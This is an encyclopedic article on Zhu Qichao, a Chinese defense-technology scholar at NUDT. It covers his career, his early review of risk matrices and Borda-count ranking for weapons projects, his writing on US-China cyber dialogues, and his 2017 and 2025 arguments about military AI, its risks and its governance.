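# Zhu Qichao: Career and Work of a Chinese Scholar of Defense Technology and Military AI

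## Zhu Qichao's university, training and posts

Zhu Qichao (朱启超) is a Chinese scholar of defense technology and national security. Zhu works in Changsha at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military's university for science and engineering. By 2025 Zhu was director of its National Defense Science and Technology Strategy Research Think Tank (国防科技战略研究智库, "the NUDT think tank").

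Zhu's name comes up in discussions of military AI because Zhu writes on the subject from inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and of China, and sometimes for foreign readers. *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (Zhu, 2017), an opinion article for the English-language newspaper China Daily, called for an international law on the use of AI as a weapon. *AI Empowerment of National Security*, a longer article Zhu published in Chinese in 2025, urged China to bring AI into every part of its security system while building controls against the risks.

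One term behind this work is intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's name for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida (2022) describes a debate among PLA writers who expect AI and human officers to complement each other in making command decisions. Some of them think the change could amount to a revolution in war, depending on how far the technology develops. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) calls "intelligentization" the focus of China's recent military reforms.

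The other term, the holistic approach to national security, is the Chinese leadership's doctrine that security covers technology, the economy, society and other fields as well as defense. Zhu used it in 2025 without defining it, as Chinese authors writing for a domestic audience usually can. The doctrine helps explain why someone at a military university writes about border surveillance and infrastructure protection in the same article as combat drones.

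### A university inside the military

NUDT answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. According to Xi (2026), in *国防科技大学校长调整*, a China Youth Daily report on a change of president at NUDT, the Commission rebuilt the university in 2017 from six institutions: the old NUDT, four military colleges (international relations, defense information, communications, and electronic engineering), and the meteorology and oceanography college of another PLA university. The Commission also moved in a research institute from its own Equipment Development Department. The university that employs Zhu today is therefore much larger and more varied than the one that appears in the earliest papers, although its English name has stayed the same.

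NUDT is also an elite university by civilian standards. It was the only military school in Project 985, the Chinese state's funding program for a small group of leading universities, and the only one in the first round of its successor program. Its president in June 2026, Lei Yongjun, was a major general whose research career focused on the structure of solid rocket motors. The previous president, Li Xiang, also a major general, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

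A scholar at NUDT therefore works for the military, though not necessarily as an officer, since PLA universities also employ civilians. This matters when reading Zhu's work. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five members of the Chinese military, accusing them of hacking for commercial secrets. *中美网络安全战略博弈* ("The China-US strategic contest over cybersecurity"; Zhu, 2014) put the charge in quotation marks and advised China to collect chains of evidence on cybercrime launched from US territory, so that it could answer any further indictment in kind. Zhu worked for the same armed forces as the five accused, although an academic at a civilian university in Beijing might well have written the same thing.

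Zhu also criticized China in the same article. He judged that its strategic preparation for cyber threats lagged that of the United States by more than ten years, perhaps twenty, and complained that it was bad at explaining its own policies abroad. Such writing is decent evidence of how an informed insider argues in public, but it is not a statement of PLA policy. No source shows how much influence Zhu has on policy.

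### From project management to security strategy

The record of Zhu's career begins with *Risk Matrix Method and Its Application in the Field of Technical Project* (2003), a paper on the risk matrix, a table that rates each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A Chinese engineering journal received the manuscript in June 2002 and published it the following January. The affiliation given is the Management School of NUDT, which hints at a background in management or systems engineering rather than weapons design or international relations. It does not show whether Zhu was then a student or a member of staff.

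The record then has no dated post or publication for nearly a decade. The best guide to the years that follow is the footnotes to the 2014 article, which list several of Zhu's earlier pieces. In 2012 Zhu published a two-page article in English on President Obama's "pivot" of US forces to the Pacific, with a subtitle that predicted an arms race. In 2013 Zhu published a newspaper commentary on Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance and, with Huang Changyun and Zhang Huang, a journal article on cyber deterrence and cloud computing. By then Zhu's subject had plainly changed to strategy between great powers, which Zhu approached through technology.

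The earliest dated record of Zhu's posts is the author note to the 2014 article, which lists Zhu as director of NUDT's 国家安全与军事战略研究中心 (Center for National Security and Military Strategy Studies) and as an associate research fellow (副研究员). Chinese institutions have separate research and teaching ranks, and an associate research fellow is equivalent to an associate professor, one rank below the top. Directing a center at that rank suggests that Zhu was in mid-career.

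Three years later, in June 2017, a China Daily photo caption identified Zhu as "director and professor" of the Center for National Security and Strategic Studies at NUDT. This name omits the word "military" but is most likely a looser English rendering of the same center's name, since Zhu directed both, though no source confirms that they are the same. If the caption is exact, Zhu became a full professor between mid-2014 and mid-2017, but English-language editors in China often write "professor" for a full research fellow (研究员).

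The center's fate after the 2017 reorganization is unknown. The NUDT think tank had appeared in print by 2020, in an author note for the doctoral student Long Kun. Zhu's link to it dates from 2025, when the author note to the article on AI and national security listed director as his only title. The think tank may have absorbed the older center, or both may still exist and Zhu may have moved from one to the other.

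The think tank's work is nearly as hard to determine. Its name indicates research on strategy for defense science and technology, and in Chinese usage a "think tank" (智库) is often an advisory unit within a state body, without the independence that the English word can suggest. Zhu's 2025 article fits that role. It opens with a Communist Party resolution and a speech by Xi Jinping, surveys what foreign militaries are doing with AI, and ends with recommendations for the Chinese state. But it appeared under Zhu's name alone, so it is weak evidence of what the unit as a whole produces. There is no known public account of the unit's staff, founding date or reports.

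Zhu's degrees, supervisor and military rank, if any, remain unknown. China Youth Daily reported the birth year, home province, doctorate, rank, posts and prizes of NUDT's president, but no similar profile of Zhu is available.

### One name, possibly more than one person

No profile of Zhu is available, and no other source connects the Zhu Qichao of the 2003 paper to the director of 2025. The only evidence that they are the same person is that they share a university and the same name in Chinese characters.

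Zhu's name alone would not be enough to identify his work, because Central South University, also in Changsha, employs a marketing lecturer called 朱启超. The lecturer signs English papers "Qichao Zhu", as the NUDT scholar has done, and has also published on AI, in a study of how consumers judge plagiarism by machines. The lecturer took a first degree in 2017 and so cannot have written about defense projects in 2003 or directed a center in 2014, but a search for Zhu's work by name will return both people's work mixed together.

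There is strong evidence that the records from 2014 to 2025 refer to one person, because the university and field stay the same and Zhu directs a unit devoted to security strategy at each date. The link to 2003 is less certain because both the school and the subject differ. But the risk paper took its method from the US Department of Defense's weapons purchasing, a natural starting point for someone who would later direct research on defense technology. The two are probably the same person, which a curriculum vitae could confirm or rule out.

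### Contacts with foreign researchers

The one international event on record for Zhu is the third session of NUDT's international seminar on national security and the development of science and technology, held in Changsha on 17 and 18 June 2013. Zhu contributed a paper in English that proposed a framework for understanding cyber issues through "cross-domain" security, in which a threat in one field, such as cyberspace, spills into others, such as space. Zhu also wrote up the meeting for the journal 现代国际关系 (Contemporary International Relations), again with Huang Changyun and Zhang Huang.

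The university had started the series in 2009 and, according to Zhu, invited experts from US think tanks or universities every time. Zhu valued the format because an academic meeting left both sides room to talk, and he thought it served to some extent as "academic diplomacy". The 2014 article does not name the American guests or report their reply to Zhu's paper.

No source shows Zhu attending the Beijing Xiangshan Forum (China's annual defense conference), joining an unofficial dialogue outside NUDT or holding a visiting post abroad, though none rules these out.

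Zhu followed such dialogues closely. The 2014 article describes three channels of "track two" contact on cybersecurity, meaning talks between scholars that governments authorize but do not conduct. The most regular was a series run by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which had met eight times with officials from both governments observing. The Brookings Institution organized another. The third, between the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies and the Pacific Forum, a US research institute, had increasingly covered cyber topics.

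Zhu assessed these talks, official and unofficial, rather bleakly. The Americans usually chose the topics and the Chinese defended their positions. The two sides spent much of the time on definitions, but after years of meetings they still did not agree on basic terms. Each also put a lot of effort into trying to learn the other's intentions. Zhu attributed part of the trouble to how differently the two countries saw their own strength. Chinese participants took overwhelming US technical superiority for granted, while Americans pointed to the growth of companies such as Huawei and no longer felt safe.

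Zhu thought part of the remedy lay within China, which needed deeper research on cyber policy and people trained in diplomacy, law and communication, because too many Chinese still regarded the subject as a matter for technicians. Zhu recommended exchanges between think tanks as one way to convey China's position.

Zhu also noticed a flaw in how the two channels worked together. Scholars would test a subject first, officials would take it over once it had matured, and the scholars' channel would then close. If the officials stopped talking, there was no other channel to fall back on. Officials did stop talking in 2014, when China responded to the indictments by suspending an intergovernmental working group on cyber issues that had first met only the previous July. Zhu proposed keeping both channels open at once, so that some contact would continue if one broke down.

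The argument is sensible, though Zhu had an institutional interest in it as director of a center at a university that hosted such meetings. In 2017 Zhu called for a "double-track security dialogue" on AI, sponsored by think tanks from all countries, to cover the spread of the technology and the risk of war through miscalculation. The 2025 article again calls for work on several tracks, including bilateral channels with the United States and the European Union.

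## Early work on risk in weapons-technology projects

Zhu's earliest known publication, *Risk Matrix Method and Its Application in the Field of Technical Project*, is about how to tell which parts of a weapons-technology project most need attention before they go wrong. Zhu and his coauthors, Kuang Xinghua and Shen Yongping, asked whether a method widely used at the US Department of Defense would also suit projects in China. Their six-page paper appeared in the review section of 中国工程科学 (Strategic Study of CAE), the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

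The Chinese abstract describes those projects as 国防预研 (defense "pre-research"), which means work on technologies that a future weapon may need, before anyone commits to building the weapon. The English abstract refers only to "technical" and "high-tech" projects. According to the Chinese abstract, the paper also analyzes the method's strengths, weaknesses and range of use, then offers ideas for managing risk in Chinese projects.

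Anyone can read the abstracts and references on the journal's website, but reading the article requires an account. The public material shows what the authors set out to assess, but not which strengths and weaknesses they found or what steps their framework for China contained.

### Why the authors looked to the United States

The authors' stated reason was that the Defense Department had always taken the risks of technical projects seriously. They described the risk matrix as one of its most popular tools for managing risk in acquisition, the development and purchase of military equipment. Another Chinese review, *Status Quo and Prospect of Research on Technical Risk for Weapon System*, helps explain this interest. It called technical risk the main cause of overspending, delay and poor performance in weapons development, and found it at almost every stage.

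Eight of the 11 references in the 2003 review are in English, including the Defense Department's guide to acquisition risk, a NASA report and two articles from a US Air Force logistics journal. The newest dates from July 2001, less than a year before the authors submitted their manuscript. The three Chinese references are a book on planning weapons development and two 1998 theses on project evaluation, one of them about defense pre-research. None has the word "risk" in its title, which suggests that the authors found little Chinese writing on risk to build on.

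The Air Force's Electronic Systems Center developed the method only in 1995, according to *Performing A Baseline Assessment to Manage Risks Using Risk Matrix*, a tutorial from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Budgets were shrinking, requirements changed quickly, and program offices needed help deciding where to put scarce resources. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, then turned the method into a spreadsheet program and added new ways of ranking risks. Zachary Lansdowne, who co-wrote MITRE's user guide, is an author of four of the works that Zhu and the two co-authors cited.

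### From a list of risks to a ranking

The Air Force version starts with a workshop, where people who know the program list its requirements, the technology available for each one, and what could keep that technology from meeting it. They then rate the impact of each risk on a five-step scale. A critical risk would make the program fail. A serious one would cause major cost increases or delays, moderate and minor ones would cause smaller increases, and a negligible one would have no effect.

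The group then estimates how likely each risk is. MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit* divides probability into five bands, from "very unlikely" (up to 10%) to "very likely" (above 90%). With both ratings settled, the group reads the level of risk from a table. The Air Force's default table sets these probabilities for each level:

| Impact | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | never | up to 10% | above 10% |
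| Serious | never | up to 90% | above 90% |
| Moderate | up to 10% | 11% to 90% | above 90% |
| Minor | up to 40% | 41% to 90% | above 90% |
| Negligible | up to 60% | above 60% | never |

Many risks tie when a long list has only three possible levels. In one real application, seven risks tied for first place, 32 for second and 19 for third, so the ranking was little help to a manager with the resources to fix only four.

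MITRE's analysts took their remedy, the Borda count, from voting theory. The method goes back to an 18th-century French proposal for elections and ranks items by adding up their positions under several criteria. The abstracts of the 2003 review do not mention it, but two of the references deal with ranking methods of this kind, so the review very probably covered it. One of them, Lansdowne's *Ordinal ranking methods for multicriterion decision making* (1996), compares Borda's method with four others. All five use only the order of the items under each criterion, so analysts don't have to invent numerical scores.

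The usual formula is:

b_i = Σ_k (N − r_ik)

Here N is the number of risks, k is the criterion (impact or probability), and r_ik is the number of risks ranked above risk i on that criterion. The risk with the largest b_i ranks first.

As an illustration, take three invented risks in a radar project. A new chip might not work at all (A), which would be critical but has less than a 10% chance of happening. A supplier will probably deliver late (B), with serious consequences. The software has an even chance of needing another round of tests (C), a moderate problem. All three come out as "medium" in the table above. The Borda count separates them:

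| Risk | Risks above it on impact | Risks above it on probability | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | (3 − 0) + (3 − 2) = 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | (3 − 1) + (3 − 0) = 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | (3 − 2) + (3 − 1) = 3 |

The late supplier comes first, although the chip could make the whole project fail. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* breaks ties by giving priority to the risk with the larger impact, which would put the chip first. Choosing between the two rules means deciding how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

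In the Air Force's original version of the formula, r_ik is the risk's own rank, counting from 1, and tied risks share the average of their ranks. Two later Chinese studies, *Risk factors and risk level assessment* and *Food safety risk assessment and countermeasures in China based on risk matrix*, instead define r_ik as the number of risks that rank higher, as in the table above. The change does not affect the order of the risks in the illustration, where the original version gives A 2, B 3 and C 1.

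Ties can make the two versions produce different rankings. Suppose the team adds two more risks exactly like A, both critical and very unlikely. If the team counts higher-ranking risks, A and its two copies score 8 each and B scores 7, so B drops from first place to fourth although nothing about the supplier has changed. Under the original version, B still leads by 5 to 4. Zhu and the co-authors relied on the American sources, which suggests they used the original version, though this cannot be confirmed from the abstracts.

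MITRE's software continued to rank the risks in the next stage, when the team worked to reduce them. The team gave every task in its plan a color that stood for a chance of failure: 0 for a finished task, 10% for one on schedule, 50% for one that might run late and 100% for one that nobody could carry out. If every task has to succeed and the tasks are independent, the plan's chance of failure is 1 minus the product of the tasks' chances of success. A plan with one finished task, one on schedule and one that may run late has a 55% chance of failing (1 − 1 × 0.9 × 0.5). This figure then replaced the original probability in the Borda count, so the ranking changed as work proceeded. Zhu and the co-authors cited a 1999 paper by Lansdowne on tracking progress in this way, and in their English abstract they mentioned mitigating risks as well as assessing them.

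### Criticism of risk matrices

The main criticism is that coarse categories can put risks in the wrong order. The Air Force's table rates a 91% chance of a small cost increase as high risk but a 90% chance of a major one as medium. The same problem appears in the Air Force's own demonstration, a radio program with seven risks. Pilots were very likely to disagree about the radio's control head, and this risk was rated high although it was minor. Poor antenna performance was rated medium, although it was also likely and would have had serious consequences. The Borda count reversed the two and ranked the antenna second overall, so it can be used to check the matrix as well as to break ties.

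Wall (2011), at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, criticized risk matrices more broadly in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*. Wall took the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years as an example and supposed that experts already had a full simulation of what might happen. Wall then tried three plausible sets of boundaries between categories. The risk fell in different cells depending on the boundaries, and none of the three sets put it clearly in one cell. Under the first set, the outcome had about a one-third chance of counting as "marginal" and a two-thirds chance of counting as "serious". Even with a full simulation, someone still had to choose where to place the risk.

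Wall's deeper objection is that the matrix omits the decision maker's preferences. Many organizations number the categories and multiply the numbers, which makes a "serious" outcome three times as bad as a "negligible" one because it sits in the third column. A decision maker might consider a catastrophe five times as bad as a serious loss, but the matrix can't show this. Wall also distrusted the estimates, because people, including experts, tend to treat very small probabilities as zero and very large ones as certainty.

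The Borda count avoids the arbitrary multiplication, but most of the other objections still apply. The estimates are just as subjective, impact and probability carry equal weight whatever the decision maker prefers, and a narrow lead on one criterion counts as much as a huge one.

Defenders of the matrix usually say that it helps people order a discussion. MITRE told users that a probability need not be exact as long as the group estimated all the risks consistently. Users were to make sure everyone agreed before moving on, or get a decision from the program manager. On this view, the benefit comes from engineers and managers arguing over the same list and recording what they decided.

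The defense is stronger for pre-research than for earthquakes, because geologists have long records of past earthquakes, whereas nobody has failure statistics for a component that does not exist yet. Wall considered missing data a poor excuse and wanted experts to spend their time building a model with ranges for the uncertain quantities. Wall thought this would take no longer than filling in a matrix, but gave no measurements to support the claim. A matrix seems reasonable for a first sort of a new project's problems but much weaker as a basis for dividing a budget, which was one of the uses program offices wanted it for.

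### Other Chinese work, and Zhu's training

Other Chinese researchers also took up the method. Three years later, in the same journal, Li, Wei and colleagues (2006) applied it to the purchase of a particular weapon in *The Application of Risk Matrix to Acquisition Risk Evaluation*. Some of them worked at the equipment research academy of the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was then called. Their 16 references include three of the American works that Zhu and his co-authors had used, but not the 2003 review. Chinese defense researchers were evidently finding the American literature by more than one route, so crediting Zhu with bringing the method to China would be an overstatement.

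Food-safety researchers later used the same method, combining the risk matrix with the Borda count to sort 5,354 incidents from 2003 to 2019. They found that meat was the riskiest category. Their work has no known link to Zhu's.

Journal pages confirm only one paper by Zhu on project risk from the 2000s, so the case for an early specialty in the subject rests on that article. It applies management science to defense, which fits its authors' affiliation with a management school. Writing it required a working knowledge of English-language technical literature and of how the Pentagon runs its projects. Zhu is listed first of its three authors, a position that usually marks the main contributor. Because the article reviews existing methods, however, it is poor evidence of how much mathematics or engineering Zhu had studied.

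Zhu is not known to have traced his later interest in the dangers of AI to this early work, though the 2025 article also makes proposals for managing risk.

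## Writing on AI, war and national security

After the cybersecurity articles of 2013 and 2014, Zhu's next known publication on technology and war was about AI. "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare", written with Wang Jingling and Li Daguang, appeared in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, on 23 January 2017. Kania (2017) cites it in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the PLA's early thinking about AI. Kania does not give Zhu's employer, but the name, the subject and the newspaper all suggest that this is the NUDT scholar.

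Many PLA writers took up AI around that time. The program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in the spring of 2016, and the PLA held workshops on what the match meant for military command. People from NUDT attended one of them. China's national AI plan followed in July 2017. As far as Kania could tell, the PLA still had no official strategy for AI, and its officers and academics were speculating.

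Zhu's China Daily article also dates from 2017. The next publication on AI known to be Zhu's is the long article of 2025.

Foreign analysts have made little visible use of this work. Kania cites the PLA Daily article for the idea that data is the strategic resource of the information age and gains value as AI helps people mine it, and attributes this to "prominent PLA strategists". In another note, Kania cites an article with the same title and date, but credits it to Li alone, for a list of likely military uses: unmanned weapons, help for commanders, and the extension of human stamina, skill and intellect. The two articles are probably the same. Li was a professor at the PLA's National Defense University who had published on space warfare, so the ideas may have been Li's as much as Zhu's.

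The other survey, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), quotes dozens of Chinese publications. The main text does not name Zhu, but it names hardly any of the people it quotes.

### Two views that Zhu rejects

The 2025 article appeared in issue 9 of Frontiers, the academic edition of the magazine People's Forum. The English version is an unofficial translation, so odd phrasing may come from the translator.

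Zhu begins the article by rejecting two views of AI and security. "Technological instrumentalism" treats AI as a tool that makes security work more efficient, while "risk-originalism" treats it as a new kind of threat. Zhu thinks both miss how AI changes the institutions that use it and the balance of power among states. But Zhu names nobody who holds either view, and a person could hold both. Zhu comes close to holding both for much of the article, which lists what AI makes faster and then what it makes dangerous. The claims about institutions and power go beyond the two views.

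Zhu's own account covers technology, institutions and power. The part on technology is mainly about prediction. Sensors supply data, machine learning picks out patterns and rates threats, and automated systems adjust the response. Zhu expects security agencies to move from reacting to events to forecasting them.

Rare events are hard to forecast, though. Suppose a border system watches a million movements a year, 100 of them hostile, and correctly judges 99% of the hostile movements and 99% of the harmless ones. It would catch 99 hostile movements and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Zhu does not discuss false alarms, but Su and Yuan quote some Chinese specialists in nuclear early warning who do, and who worry that people will find it hard to step in and stop a false alarm.

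Zhu describes several weaknesses in how people in institutions make decisions: leaders get more information than they can absorb, reports lose accuracy as they move up the bureaucracy, agencies withhold data from one another, and officials rely on experience and fall into groupthink. Zhu argues that algorithms can make up for some of these weaknesses, provided the political system keeps the algorithms in check through review and continuous oversight.

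Zhu also concedes that the barriers between agencies have in some ways hardened in the age of information technology. This is a reason to doubt that more technology will remove them, since an agency that withholds data from other agencies can also withhold it from a shared system. Similarly, Zhu credits machine learning with avoiding confirmation bias but warns that neural networks may have hidden systematic biases of their own.

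In the part on power, Zhu writes that AI widens the gap between the countries that lead in it and those that depend on others for it, and expects it to redistribute power internationally. Zhu thinks China has an opening for "overtaking on the curve", a driving metaphor for passing a rival at a bend. The phrase was already familiar in the PLA. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, using it about military AI in 2017.

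### Uses of AI, with foreign examples

Zhu then surveys what AI already does for national security:

| Field | What AI does | Zhu's main example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Combines text, satellite images and sensor data and flags threats | Gotham, a system from the US company Palantir |
| Decision support | Proposes plans and speeds up the choice of weapon for a target | Deep Green, a US research program, and the US Army's Project Convergence exercises |
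| Unmanned systems | Lets drones and robots adapt to their surroundings with less remote control | Autonomous Warrior, a US, British and Australian exercise with more than 30 types of unmanned system |
| Infrastructure | Detects attacks, predicts how failures spread and helps with repair | The AI Cyber Challenge, a US contest to find and fix software flaws automatically |

Zhu's more warlike examples include a four-legged robot with a rifle and an AI system for finding targets, which the US Marine Corps had supplied to special forces. Zhu also describes how Ukraine used Palantir's software to match images from satellites, drones and social media when choosing targets.

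For infrastructure, Zhu recommends graph neural networks, programs that learn from networks of connected points. In a power grid, the points would be substations and the connections power lines. Given enough data on past failures, such a program could estimate which other substations would fail if one went down, and engineers could reinforce those first.

Zhu names no Chinese system in this survey. The choice is typical of the field. Su and Yuan found that Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command concentrates on China's competitors, and that authors linked to the PLA are less open about China's own work. Foreign readers can therefore learn from Zhu's article which American projects impressed a well-placed Chinese scholar, but very little about what the PLA has built.

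One of the American examples is badly dated. Zhu writes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Deep Green "in recent years". Kania cites a trade article about the program from 3 June 2008 and a conference paper from later that summer, so the program began at least 17 years before Zhu's article appeared.

The name plays on Deep Blue, the chess computer. According to a Chinese analysis that Su and Yuan quote, the software would infer the opponent's intentions, apply preset rules about the battlefield and generate several plans, and the commander would choose one without having to work through the details. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University had analyzed the program at length in a 2016 lecture, so PLA readers had plenty of information about it. Zhu's mistake barely affects the general argument, but it makes an old project look like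 a sign of a current race.

The other doubtful example is the claim that AI in the Project Convergence exercises cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. Zhu names four AI systems behind this result but gives no source, year, weapon or distance. The distance matters because a howitzer shell needs more than a minute to fly 30 kilometers. The figure is believable for a nearby target, or for the time it takes to pick a weapon and pass on the order to fire, but not as a general claim about the time from detection to impact.

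### The dangers

Zhu treats opacity as the main technical danger. A neural network computes its answer using a huge number of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read the reason for the answer from them. Zhu suggests two remedies. Explainable AI uses methods that show what a model based its answer on, and formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Someone must first write that specification, which is feasible for a rule such as "never open both valves at once" but very hard for one such as "report only real threats".

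Zhu also worries that systems may interact in ways nobody predicted. Zhu gives no example, but a hypothetical case would be two rival states that each let software set the alert level on a shared border. If one system detected extra patrols and raised its alert, the other could detect the change and do the same, bringing both sides close to a crisis before any officer had looked at the original patrols.

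Zhu also warns about federated learning, a way for several organizations to train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the resulting adjustments. Zhu first writes that this solves the privacy problem, then notes, more accurately, that the adjustments can leak information about the records.

Zhu calls the political danger the "algorithmic governance paradox". AI makes security decisions more precise, but when officials cannot explain a decision, the usual ways of holding them responsible may stop working. Zhu does not say who should be answerable to whom. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and Su and Yuan think the Party's insistence on commanding the military may limit some of the risks of AI in nuclear command. Six years earlier, Kania was less reassured, and thought the PLA might be more willing than the US military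 to take people out of decisions if doing so gave it an advantage. Zhu's article is consistent with either view, because Zhu lists "human supervision" as a layer of the new decision system but also reports, without objecting, that machines already act as "decision-making subjects" in blocking cyberattacks and moving troops.

Finally, rules lag behind the technology. Zhu describes global cooperation on digital governance, beyond the regional level, as almost completely stalled.

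### What Zhu proposes

Zhu wants China to make its own chips and basic software for building AI, and to develop algorithms that resist interference and whose output can be explained. Military needs would guide the research, and industry would turn the results into products. Self-reliance has an obvious appeal, since Chinese analysts, according to Su and Yuan, see dependence on American technology as one of the main obstacles to China's progress in AI. But Zhu does not mention that insisting on Chinese chips would delay the adoption he calls for if they are slower than foreign ones.

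Within China, supervision would vary with the use of the system, and a "negative list" would cover core areas of national security. In Chinese economic regulation, a negative list sets out what is restricted or forbidden and leaves everything else open. Zhu names no items for the list, and it is unclear whether it would ban certain uses of AI or mark out sensitive fields that need special permission. Grading also requires a scale, and Zhu's work does not provide one, which is surprising because his first known paper was about the risk matrix.

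Zhu also recommends ethical review, controlled testing of new technology, audits of algorithms and rules for data, but does not specify an auditor or a penalty in the article. An auditor of a targeting system would need access to secret data and enough authority to stop a project that commanders wanted, which would be hard to arrange inside a military.

Zhu wants China to work through the United Nations on controlling the military use of AI and defining data sovereignty, a state's authority over its data. China would base technical cooperation on how much it trusted each partner, working more closely with others through groups such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. It would use dialogues with the United States and the European Union as "buffer zones" for managing risk.

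Zhu does not say whether these buffer zones would include a hotline, advance notice of tests or just regular meetings. Zhu's 2014 proposal to keep official and scholarly channels open at the same time was more specific.

If AI redistributes power among states as much as Zhu believes, the leading states also have little reason to accept limits on it. A Chinese article quoted by Su and Yuan argues that arms control tends to work for weapons with terrible effects but limited military value, and to fail for weapons that can decide a war. Zhu hopes to avoid a zero-sum contest, yet also urges China to use AI to overtake its rivals.

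### Speed against control

Zhu wants China to adopt AI faster and control it more tightly, and calls the goal a "dynamic balance" between innovation and security. The two aims conflict in some uses of AI but not in others.

Speed and human control conflict most in combat. Zhu sees speed as the advantage in the American exercises, and elsewhere the article welcomes autonomous responses within seconds. A person who has a few seconds to approve a strike can do little more than trust the machine. Some of the Chinese authors that Su and Yuan quote similarly argue that shorter decision times in a crisis make accidental escalation more likely.

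The conflict is much weaker in protecting infrastructure. Software that searches a water company's code for flaws can run overnight, and an engineer can check each repair before installing it. Intelligence analysis is in between, since only some reports can wait for a second opinion.

People can also control a system before it is used, by testing it and limiting where it may operate. Zhu's proposals for testing and graded supervision lean toward this approach. They could reconcile the two aims reasonably well, but only if Zhu specified which decisions are too important or too fast to hand over to the system, which he never does.

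### Compared with China's official position

The Chinese government has been more explicit about human control than Zhu was in 2025. According to Su and Yuan, its 2021 position paper on military AI stated that people must control the relevant weapon systems and that efforts must be made to ensure that people can suspend these systems at any time. A July 2022 working paper allowed acceptable autonomous weapons a high degree of autonomy as long as they stayed under human control. Zhu does not propose such a rule or a ban on any specific weapon.

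Zhu's position on technology and trade is close to the government's. In the 2021 paper the government objected to "man-made barriers" and to "overstretching the notion of national security", and in a 2022 paper on AI ethics it opposed exclusive groups and the obstruction of other countries' technological development. Zhu likewise accuses certain major powers of restricting others' access to AI to preserve their dominance. The complaint about overstretching fits awkwardly with the rest of Zhu's article, in which he welcomes an ever-expanding concept of national security.

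Zhu's article and the Chinese government's position are both vague. Su and Yuan point out that the government never defined the "responsible" development it called for, and one Chinese author they quote complains of considerable ambiguity in China's position on autonomous weapons. Other Chinese writers in the survey are far more specific than Zhu. One suggests agreements not to use autonomous weapons against nuclear facilities, space assets or critical infrastructure. Another wants the nuclear powers to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but Zhu's article contains no proposal on that subject.
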